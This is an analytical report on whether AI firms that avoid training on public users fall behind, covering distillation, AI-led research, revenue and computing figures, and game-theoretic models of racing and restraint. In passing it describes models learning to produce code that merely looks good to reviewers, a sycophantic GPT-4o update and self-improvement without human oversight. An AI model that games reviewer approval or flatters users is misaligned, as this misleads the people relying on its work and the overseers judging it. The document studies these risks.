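User data can help developers choose training tasks even when experts write them. Barber and Denain note that Cursor can build training tasks from its user data, and one of their interviewees thought that task writers need to know how people use the tools. A restricted firm that guesses wrongly about what engineers do could spend a lot of money training its models on the wrong tasks.

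### Simulated users and public logs

Simulated users are cheap, and a developer can produce as many as it likes. They are useful for practising conversations in which the user gives instructions bit by bit. But Li and colleagues found that simulated users' reactions are much tidier than those of real people. Jackson and colleagues trained Cursor's agent on real users partly because, they say, simulating users unavoidably adds modelling error.

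For a firm that restricts itself for safety reasons, the more basic objection is that a simulated user is itself a human model, so using one to make up for missing user data would break the firm's own rule.

Public chat logs such as WildChat are free and come from real users, but they contain few advanced technical problems, and the user reactions in them have done little to improve scores on standard benchmarks. Yin and colleagues' experiment with public prompts suggests that the logs are good enough to make a model pleasant to talk to, and a firm that sells engineering tools may not need much more than that.

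### Copying from stronger models

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts a test in which DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's solutions scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. For a firm that is behind, distillation can be both cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning.

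Distillation also weakens the flywheel directly. If a general firm's model has learned something technical from its users, its answers reflect that, and a rival that trains on those answers learns it too without having any users.

However, a restricted firm can't rely entirely on copying other models. The main US developers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a firm that respects those terms has to copy openly released models, which are not the strongest. A copied model also rarely becomes much better than its teacher. A firm that wants to keep its AI from modeling humans would also have to select the teacher's answers carefully, because a general assistant has learned to please people, and the copy may pick up that habit along with the mathematics.

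### AI that does AI research

The newest substitute is using a developer's own models to improve their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. Reuters reported, in a story carried by KSL, that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any of it. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time.

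The estimate is rougher than it looks because Claude models assessed Claude's own contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation.

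Outside evidence is consistent with this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that the company's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

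Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this doesn't imply eight times as much research. In a common economic model, if coding and other work count equally and only the coding increases, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. METR (2026) tried several such models in an earlier note, from July, and all of them gave more than a twofold increase, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

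A restricted firm could run this loop without any public users. Writing training code and running experiments is technical work, and a program can check many of the results. Choosing which experiment to run depends more on judgement, but models are improving at that too. The Next Web reports that Claude's score for choosing the next step rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 in an Anthropic test that used difficult moments from real research sessions.

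Getting started is difficult because a model that is too weak to do research can't speed it up. Anthropic's researchers use a model that the company also trains on coding sessions from consumers who allow it. If the general firm reaches a useful level first, its research will speed up first, and the capability gap could grow for reasons that have little to do with users' reactions. Using AI for research therefore frees a restricted firm from needing the public's data but makes being behind a greater disadvantage. It also risks what Kaplan describes as recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) without human oversight.

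### Specialists against general firms

If conversations with the public were essential to technical skill, specialist developers should do worse than general ones on the same tasks. BloombergGPT, a language model the financial data company Bloomberg trained on its own large archive, looks like an early example. In Hosanagar's cautionary account, the model beat GPT-3 on financial tasks when it came out, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overtook it within a year.

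He concludes that a store of special data is worth little unless a product keeps adding to it. But public feedback probably doesn't explain GPT-4's success. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT launched. It was a much stronger general model. BloombergGPT is better evidence that a specialized model can be outperformed by one trained at a larger scale. Finance is also partly about people, so it is an awkward stand-in for chemistry.

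Mathematics allows a fairer comparison because every firm can attempt the same problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their general models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic, a start-up that works only on mathematical AI, reported the same result with computer-checked proofs. A specialist without a mass-market chatbot therefore matched two of the largest general firms.

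General models have since moved on to much harder problems. Users' reactions probably don't explain this progress, because few people can judge whether a step towards a difficult proof is promising, whereas Lean can check each completed step. Conversations with users may still help a little by making a model easier for a mathematician to direct.

Computing power and talent are more likely explanations. A large general firm can afford a very capable model and hire first-rate mathematicians to work with it. A restricted firm with the same resources might do as well, but this is untested because no such firm exists. The developers with the most computing power all serve the public.

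In biology and materials science, specialist and general models often do different jobs, so their scores are hard to compare. AlphaFold 3 was trained largely on structures that scientists determined in laboratories. A general assistant can read the literature, plan an experiment and use a tool like AlphaFold when it needs a structure. The Sage model combines the two approaches. It receives some rewards for making good use of predictions given to it as input and others for matching scientific labels. Here the language model has to interpret the scientist's question, but the predictions don't depend on chat data.

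AlphaFold also shows why specialists are hard to count. Google DeepMind built it inside a company whose billions of users funded the work, though the model learned nothing about proteins from their conversations.

### Learning from engineers means modelling them

A restricted firm would want to learn from its users most in coding, which is also where the restriction gets in the way most. If the firm rewards its model whenever an engineer keeps an edit, the model learns to predict what engineers keep, including code that only looks good to a tired reviewer. The firm then loses the independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant were trying to preserve.

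A firm could put a person between its users and the model's training. When the engineer rejects the change that uses too much memory, someone at the firm reads her complaint and writes a new test with a limit on memory use. The model learns that memory is limited by training on the test, not the complaint, and the requirement is written down where anyone can inspect it. This is slower than Cursor's five-hour cycle and needs staff, but it keeps much of the information in the complaint.

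The firm can't keep all of this data, though. Nobody can write a test for whether code is pleasant to maintain, whether a trade-off is sensible for a particular team, or what an engineer meant by a vague request. User data is hardest to replace here because the answers are facts about people. When a lesson concerns only the code or the molecule, a model can usually learn it from a test or a laboratory. A strictly restricted firm therefore loses the part of the data loop that has no good substitute.

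The human model behind autocomplete seems too narrow to worry about, as the firm might argue. Predicting whether a programmer will press a key to accept the next few words, as Cursor's Tab does, is a long way from knowing how to manipulate her. The argument is less convincing for agents. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background for hours, with users returning only to judge the finished result. They also want to tailor models to particular organisations. Feedback on a finished result is clearer than feedback on a single edit, so it is more useful for training. But the person giving it will have seen much less of how the agent did the work, so she will be easier to satisfy with something that only looks right.

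## Has serving people paid for a lead in capability?

A restricted firm that found substitutes for users' data would still lack their money. In January 2026 Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described the company's revenue loop. OpenAI buys computing power, which its researchers use to build stronger models. Stronger models lead to better products, more people pay for those products, and the revenue buys more computing power. No step involves learning from conversations, so the loop would work much the same if OpenAI deleted every chat.

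### Computing power and revenue at OpenAI

Friar supports her account with three years of figures. In the table, gigawatts measure the electrical power of the computing capacity OpenAI uses, and annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Year | Computing power | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
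| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's computing power and revenue both grew about tenfold in two years, but three data points can't show whether either caused the other. A company needs chips to answer every request, so its capacity has to grow with its sales even if none of the new chips go to research. Friar also writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears, which would mean that computing power follows demand. Investors' money could have driven both, since it pays for chips and for the free products that win customers.

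Friar is confident that more computing power would have brought in customers and revenue faster. That may well be true, but a company that is short of chips for its customers isn't necessarily short of chips for research. Research makes the next model more capable, so the revenue loop can produce a lead in capability only through the computing power that goes to research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and about half of its computing budget went to research and development.

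### Where a dollar of revenue goes

OpenAI spends part of each dollar of revenue on running its models for the customer who paid it. By October 2025 it had 70 cents left after this cost, up from 52 cents at the end of 2024, as Bergen reported in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (2025). But OpenAI also has to pay its staff and run ChatGPT for people who pay nothing, who are most of its users. Epoch AI puts its research and development costs for 2025 at $19 billion. That is close to its annualised revenue at the end of the year, and probably well above what it took in during the year, because revenue was growing so fast.

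Epoch AI also broke down spending at Anthropic and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table converts these figures into spending per dollar of revenue. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections, whereas the Chinese companies published their accounts when they listed their shares.

| Spending per dollar of revenue | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
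|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for serving users | $0.60 | $0.72 | $0.33 |
| Computing power for research | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |
| Staff and everything else | $0.64 | $2.53 | $4.44 |
| Total | $2.16 | $5.92 | $11.56 |

In 2025, Anthropic had 40 cents left from each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its users. That covered less than half of its bill for research computing alone, and investors covered the rest. At MiniMax and Z.ai, customers paid for almost none of the research. All three companies were building models mostly with outside funding that they hoped to earn back later.

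Anthropic's position changed in 2026. The table gives its results for the first three quarters, which it published in preparation for going public.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

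In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 57 cents, based on figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company. Customers now pay for all of its computing, including what it uses for research.

The published accounts don't separate research from serving. If serving customers used 30% to 40% of revenue in the third quarter, in line with OpenAI's reported margin or a little worse, then $3 billion to $5 billion was left for research computing. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in all of 2025. So Anthropic's revenue loop is real and has become powerful very quickly.

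*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on such rentals that quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company is unlikely to pay such prices unless demand exceeds the capacity it has booked, so revenue was probably driving the growth in computing power that quarter, rather than the reverse. The other main cause of the loss was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which is unrelated to the flywheel.

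OpenAI still depends on investors. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) put its operating loss at $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar it earned.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not quite comparable. When a cloud provider such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the provider's share as a cost. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of such sales by Microsoft, and since a new agreement in April 2026 it has received no share. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so its revenue lead over OpenAI looks bigger than it would under OpenAI's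 rules.

### Customers' money and investors' money

Anthropic's customers paid it $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Investors have put in $126.8 billion according to PitchBook (2026), or $141 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Either total is more than three times what customers paid over those 21 months.

Most of this money is unspent. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so since its founding it had spent only about $10 billion more than customers paid it. That is surprisingly little for a company with one of the two or three best models. It suggests that a restricted firm with patient backers might reach the frontier for a sum that governments and large companies can afford, if it also had customers. Without Anthropic's revenue, the same research would have cost its investors tens of billions more.

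Investors also respond to revenue. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, and $65 billion in May 2026 at $965 billion, after its sales had grown rapidly. In November it filed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). That would bring in $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, nearly twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year. A firm that had promised to stay out of the biggest AI markets could not expect terms like these.

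Motives other than profit can get a company started. Anthropic had no product in 2021, when its first big funding round raised $124 million for research into reliable and steerable AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long funded AI safety work, led the round. But Anthropic's May 2026 round was more than 500 times as large, and it's hard to see safety-minded donors paying for that.

A lead in capability bought through spending commitments depends on future customers as much as on past ones. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, almost all on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of it falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, roughly the same as its annualized third-quarter revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that the company can easily pay if its growth continues but could struggle if demand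 for products such as Claude Code is close to saturation.

### How much capability a larger budget buys

Suppose a general firm has four times the budget of a restricted one. To work out the general firm's lead, we need a scale for capability and an estimate of how far each doubling of computing power moves a model along that scale.

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index is a suitable scale. It combines many tests, including hard mathematics, science and programming, along with some that aren't technical. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assume that

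score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models put all of them on one scale, even though few had taken the same tests. Epoch AI then rescales the results to make the published index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

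Now assume that each doubling of computing power adds 3 points. Four times the budget is two doublings, so the general firm leads by 6 points, or about five months of progress. More generally, if a doubling adds *k* points and the budget ratio is *R*, then

lead = *k* × log₂ *R*

| Budget ratio | Lead if a doubling adds 3 points | Lead if a doubling adds 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points (2.6 months) | 6 points (5 months) |
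| 4 | 6 points (5 months) | 12 points (10 months) |
| 10 | 10 points (9 months) | 20 points (17 months) |
| 100 | 20 points (17 months) | 40 points (34 months) |

The lead depends on the ratio of the two firms' budgets, so a richer firm can keep the same lead for a long time if both firms double their budgets every year. The lead widens only if the ratio keeps rising. If the general firm tripled its budget each year while the restricted firm doubled its own, the ratio would grow by half each year and the lead by about 1.8 points, or six weeks.

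The 3 points are an assumption, and there doesn't seem to be a published figure to replace them. The nearest is in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of 809 language models. In that study, ten times the training computation raised the log-odds of a correct answer on the MMLU-Pro test by 0.79, where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Four times the computation would add about 0.48, which would take a model from 50% to 62%, or from 80% to 87%. These gains can't be converted directly into index points, because the conversion depends on how steeply MMLU-Pro scores rise with capability.

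OpenAI's growth gives a rough upper limit on how much each doubling of computing power adds to the index. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, which is 2.2 doublings. If computing power had caused the whole 14-point annual rise in the index, each doubling would have added about 6 points. Better methods must have contributed something, so the true figure should be lower. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to computing power. That share would imply 5 to 6 points per doubling, and a fourfold budget would then give a lead of nine or ten months. But their data end in March 2025, and they calculate computation from a model's size and the amount of training text, so their estimate largely misses the growth of reinforcement learning since then. The lead from a fourfold budget is probably between five and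 ten months.

Method seems to matter somewhat more for technical work. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, shared improvements in method were equivalent to an 11-fold increase in computing power, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. Individual models also varied more in efficiency. A model near the top of the range used its computing power 186 times as efficiently as one near the bottom, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. A restricted firm with very good mathematicians could therefore make up for part of a smaller budget, but it could not count on making up for all of it, because computing power still explained about three-quarters of the best models' mathematics scores.

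OpenAI's budget has not been growing relative to that of Anthropic, the other leading firm. OpenAI reportedly spent 2.7 times as much as Anthropic on cloud computing in 2024 and 2.4 times as much in 2025. Its advantage in chips fell from about 1.8 times at the end of 2024 to 1.5 times a year later, though the margins of error are wide. OpenAI had far more users throughout, so its relative lead should have grown if serving the public were enough to make a lead in resources compound.

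### Users compared with capability

The best data on who pays for AI come from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which studied card payments by 174 million US consumers. In April 2026, 2.4% of these consumers paid for an OpenAI product and 0.5% for an Anthropic one, so OpenAI had nearly five times as many paying consumers. Its lead among non-paying users is probably much greater, since ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

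Seven months later the two firms were level in capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the capability index, five points above OpenAI's previous record. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

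The same pattern goes back several years. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.77. In spring 2025 OpenAI was ahead, with 2.51 for o3 against 2.26 for Claude Opus 4, a gap equal to five or six months of frontier progress. OpenAI had lost that lead by November 2026, so its far larger user base has not given it a lasting advantage.

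Egan and colleagues found that only 20% to 45% of each provider's subscribers were still paying that provider a year later, and that switching rose around major model releases. People differed a lot in how much they wanted AI but cared much less about which company supplied it, and they increasingly treated the services as close substitutes.

People readily move to better models. The flywheel requires this, and it raises the loop gain, but it means that a lead in users lasts only until a rival releases something better. Close substitutes also push prices down, which leaves less of each dollar of revenue for research. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

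The tie between OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because business and coding customers are users too. Egan and colleagues counted neither business customers nor people on free plans. They put consumers' share of Anthropic's revenue at about 20%, compared with 60% for OpenAI at the start of 2026. By the third quarter, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. A supporter of the flywheel claim could fairly argue that Anthropic caught up by finding the users who mattered most. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) links Anthropic's success in making money from AI to the spread of Claude Code among software developers.

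That reply works better for the revenue loop than for the data loop. Developers generally don't train on business customers' data, so most of Anthropic's customers provided revenue but few conversations to train on. OpenAI had far more consumer chats and was also spending more in total, yet it only matched Anthropic. If ordinary conversations were a major source of capability, OpenAI should have been clearly ahead. The main exception is individual subscribers' coding sessions, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much those have helped.

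Other factors could also hide an effect of users on capability. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and skilled staff and published ideas move between the companies. A single index also misses specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test with images. A tie between two firms with millions of users is also weak evidence about how a firm with none would do.

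### Many users without a lead, and a lead with fewer users

Meta is a useful test because its social media apps reach billions of people and its advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year. In 2024 it trained one of its Llama models with around twice the computation used for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Meta's AI lab had computing power equal to about 1.0 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.7 million for OpenAI.

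Even so, Meta seems to have fallen behind. In 2025 it hired researchers from its rivals and made a $15 billion deal to bring in the head of Scale AI, a data company. Ho and colleagues name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among the developers of the ten most capable models late that year, and Sacra includes OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers among Anthropic's main competitors in 2026. Neither list is exhaustive, but both would probably include Meta if it were at the frontier.

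Most of Meta's users come to see posts from other people, so they supply little of the data a general assistant would learn from. A large user base can fund research, but it can also slow it down. About half of Meta's AI computing power goes to systems that choose posts and advertisements, and this work is so profitable that research has to compete with it for chips.

xAI, which makes Grok, reached the frontier with far fewer chatbot users than OpenAI. About two years after the company's founding, its Grok 4 scored 2.51 on Ho and colleagues' scale, the same as OpenAI's o3 and about three months behind GPT-5. xAI did have some users, since the social network X offered Grok to its members, and it had a great deal of investors' money and one of the world's largest collections of AI chips. Its example shows that a developer can reach the frontier without first building up a large paying public,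 but not that it can do so cheaply.

These cases suggest that computing power is necessary, that revenue is one of several ways to pay for it, and that the number of ordinary users predicts capability poorly. Only about five companies are at or near the frontier, and they differ in many ways, so nobody can reliably quantify these relationships.

### Which revenue a restricted firm could keep

A restricted firm would lose consumer subscriptions and advertising. Consumers bring in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Advertising is small even at OpenAI, which said in August 2026 that its ads were on course to earn $1 billion a year. OpenAI's president said in November that most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses.

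Business customers use AI for marketing, legal documents and customer service as well as technical work, and a firm limited to technical work would have to refuse those other uses. It would also have to be careful about selling access to its models, because other companies could use them to build general assistants. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and some of that money comes from companies building such assistants.

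Coding is the largest technical market, but it is unclear how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from it, so the estimates here use several possible shares. If a firm limited to technical work kept half of a general firm's revenue, and its research budget shrank in proportion, it would be about three to five months behind. With a quarter of the revenue it would be five to ten months behind, and with a tenth, nine to 17 months. These figures probably overstate the gap in technical work, since the restricted firm could spend its whole research budget on technical problems and would have no free users to serve.

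Scientific work would bring in much less revenue at first. Sacra finds no sign that Anthropic earns significant revenue from scientific research as a separate business, although it considers drug discovery and laboratory work promising markets. Hubinger may be right about the value of these fields, but revenue from them can't yet pay for a frontier model.

Technical customers have one advantage over consumers, in that their spending grows over time. About 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the same customers paid about nine times what they had paid a year earlier. A restricted firm would need to win over thousands of engineering departments, which is more realistic than attracting a billion consumers.

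A specialist would find it harder to keep customers than to win them. Sacra reports that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. A specialist can therefore get a first order easily, but can lose the next one just as easily if its model is a few months behind. Cheap open models make customers even harder to keep, because companies that sell coding tools can adapt these models instead of paying a leading developer. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 on a Chinese open model.

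A lag could then make itself worse. Suppose being 3 points behind costs a firm a quarter of its revenue, and each halving of its budget puts it another 3 points behind. The lost revenue adds 1.2 points to the lag, which costs the firm more revenue, and the lag settles at about 5 points. If being 3 points behind cost it half its revenue instead, the lag would never stop growing. Nobody has measured how much less technical customers spend with a firm that is slightly behind, and the answer matters more to a restricted firm than the value of any chat log.

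Investors can keep a firm with lower revenue from falling further behind, because its budget doesn't have to follow its revenue from one quarter to the next. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had much less revenue than Anthropic and its losses exceeded that revenue, but its next model still caught up with Anthropic's. A firm limited to technical work would need backers willing to fund it through similar losses.

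## How does the flywheel change the cost of keeping a restriction?

A restricted firm would probably be some months behind, mostly for lack of money rather than user data. Whether it could tolerate that delay depends largely on what its rivals do.

### One firm, every firm or most firms

If only one firm restricts itself, it bears the full relative loss. People who want a general assistant go to its rivals, which can spend the extra income on better models.

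If every leading firm accepts the same restriction, the flywheel gives none of them an advantage, because none of them serves the public. They would still earn less in total and could afford less research, and the public would have to do without assistants. OpenAI would lose more than Anthropic because it depends much more on consumers, so it would probably want something in return for giving up consumer chatbots.

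An agreement that leaves some firms out is the most awkward case, because the more firms join, the more an outsider gains by refusing. Suppose five firms share the market for assistants equally. If one exits and its customers spread evenly, each of the others goes from 20% of the market to 25%. If four exit, the last firm goes from 20% to 100%, and its revenue rises fivefold. Assume again that research budgets follow revenue and that each doubling adds 3 points to the capability index. Then if one firm exits, each of the others gains about 1 point, or less than a month of progress. If four exit, the last firm gains 7 points, or six months.

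The outsider would need enough chips to serve everybody, and it probably couldn't get them quickly. It may also start well behind the members. If it starts a year behind, or 14 points, a 7-point gain would only halve the gap. But members that kept only a quarter of their revenue would lose 6 points, cutting their lead to 1 point. A partial agreement might therefore work for a while, and for longer if it let members keep their coding customers.

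### How patient the firms have to be

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study agreements that nobody enforces. Two firms have agreed to a restriction, and in every round each firm either keeps it or breaks it. A firm earns *R* = 3 in each round when both keep the restriction, *T* = 5 in the round when only that firm breaks it, and *P* = 1 in each round after the agreement collapses. A firm that keeps the restriction while the other breaks it earns nothing in that round.

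In a single round, breaking pays better whatever the other firm does. Over many rounds, fear of the collapse can hold the agreement together. Let *w* be the weight a firm gives to the next round's earnings compared with this round's. Keeping the agreement forever is worth *R*/(1 − *w*), and breaking it now is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

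With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. If the first firm to break the agreement gained users and revenue that kept it ahead permanently, so that it earned 2 per round after the collapse instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 2/3. If the lasting lead were worth 3 per round, as much as the agreement, the threshold would be 1, and no firm that discounted the future at all would keep the agreement.

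A temporary lead does much less damage, as the table shows for a breaker that earns 2 per round at first and 1 per round later.

| How long the lead lasts after the collapse | Weight needed to keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| No lead | 0.50 |
| One round | 0.56 |
| Two rounds | 0.60 |
| Permanently | 0.67 |

The weight a firm gives to later rounds depends on more than its patience. It is low if the firm might run out of cash or expects someone to build decisive AI within the year. It also depends on the length of a round, which is the time the other firm takes to notice a breach and respond. If a round lasts a year, a firm with a weight of 0.6 per year would break an agreement that needs a weight of 0.67. If its rivals could catch it within six months, its weight per round would be √0.6, about 0.77, and it would keep the agreement.

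A rule about which products a firm may sell is easier to monitor than a rule about what its models may learn from. Rivals would notice a new public chatbot on the day it launched, but they might never find out that a firm had trained a model on its customers' coding sessions.

The threat of collapse, which the game treats as given, may also not be credible. A firm that keeps a restriction because it thinks the alternative is dangerous may not want to abandon it just to punish a rival, and the rival may know this. Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to stay out of a market looks a lot like a cartel.

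### Waiting or moving first

Loop gain determines how much a firm loses by waiting. Suppose a rival starts 10 points ahead because it serves the public and the restricted firm does not. The table shows the rival's lead at two loop gains if nothing else changes.

| Turns of the flywheel missed | Lead with a gain of 0.5 | Lead with a gain of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 77 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 185 |

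With a gain of 0.5, a firm that has waited five turns has already lost nearly all the points it would ever lose by waiting, and five more turns would add almost nothing to the loss. It can keep the restriction while it learns how dangerous the alternative is, and enter the market later if it has to. With a gain of 1.1, the firm loses another 108 points over the next five turns. Each firm may then break the agreement solely for fear that a rival will break it first, even if every firm would rather keep it.

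The bounded case looks more realistic for the data loop. Meta's reward models went out of date within weeks, so a late entrant would lose little by not having years of old conversations. It could also still win customers, since most chatbot subscribers are no longer paying the same provider a year later.

Lost income is harder to make up. While the restricted firm waits, its rivals can use their income to book computing capacity years ahead, and a late entrant may have to rent what is left at short-notice prices. A five-month lag matters little when progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if the leader's models were about to start doing much of the research and speed up their own development. In Mowshowitz's reading of its October 2026 share-sale filing, Anthropic has made this kind of self-acceleration its core business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if the plan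 fails. This loop doesn't need the public's conversations, though customers help pay for the chips it runs on.

### Racing to the precipice

How much restraint a leader can exercise also depends on how far ahead it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off race between *n* teams with a single winner. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others.

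If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 means a 40% chance. The leader can spend its lead on safety, but if it spent any more, the second team could win by dropping its own precautions.

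Giving up general assistants resembles choosing a higher *s*, since the firm trades capability for safety. At full enmity, a leader can make this trade on its own only if its lead is at least as large as the capability it gives up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were about level in November 2026, so by that condition neither company could make the trade alone.

The flywheel can make a restriction easier or harder to keep. Once it has given one firm a large lead, that firm can be safer and still stay ahead. Before then, the prospect of a lasting lead makes losing worse, which, like higher enmity, leads every team to take more risks. If the flywheel doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no safer than before.

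Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out the main feature of a flywheel, because no team in it can become more capable by serving customers. In practice, a leading firm that gave up its assistants would lose some of the income that keeps it ahead, so it would have less to spend on safety the following year.

The model may apply less to precautions that also improve a product, because firms have commercial reasons to take them. Reliability is a plausible example, since few people will pay for an agent that deletes their files. A restriction on modelling people is a much less plausible example, since users in OpenAI's A/B tests seemed to like the GPT-4o update that flattered them.

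Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. This is compatible with the repeated game, where an agreement is stronger when firms can see what their rivals are doing, because a firm's actions and its capabilities are different kinds of information. Inspectors could check whether a firm is keeping to a restriction without publishing how good its unreleased models are, and a well-designed agreement would probably try to do that.

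### Serving customers to stay at the frontier

Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded company and also sells general assistants. The argument for doing both is that a developer has to be at the frontier to study the most capable models and influence how others build them, and that staying there takes more money than donors will give. Anthropic's finances support the claim about funding, since its safety-minded early backers could not have replaced its customer revenue.

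Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to slowing down. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter essay, the company removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. Kaplan told TIME that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In June, Anthropic published a report on AI that builds AI. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, another critical piece, summarizes the report as saying that the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Fudan University also notes Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

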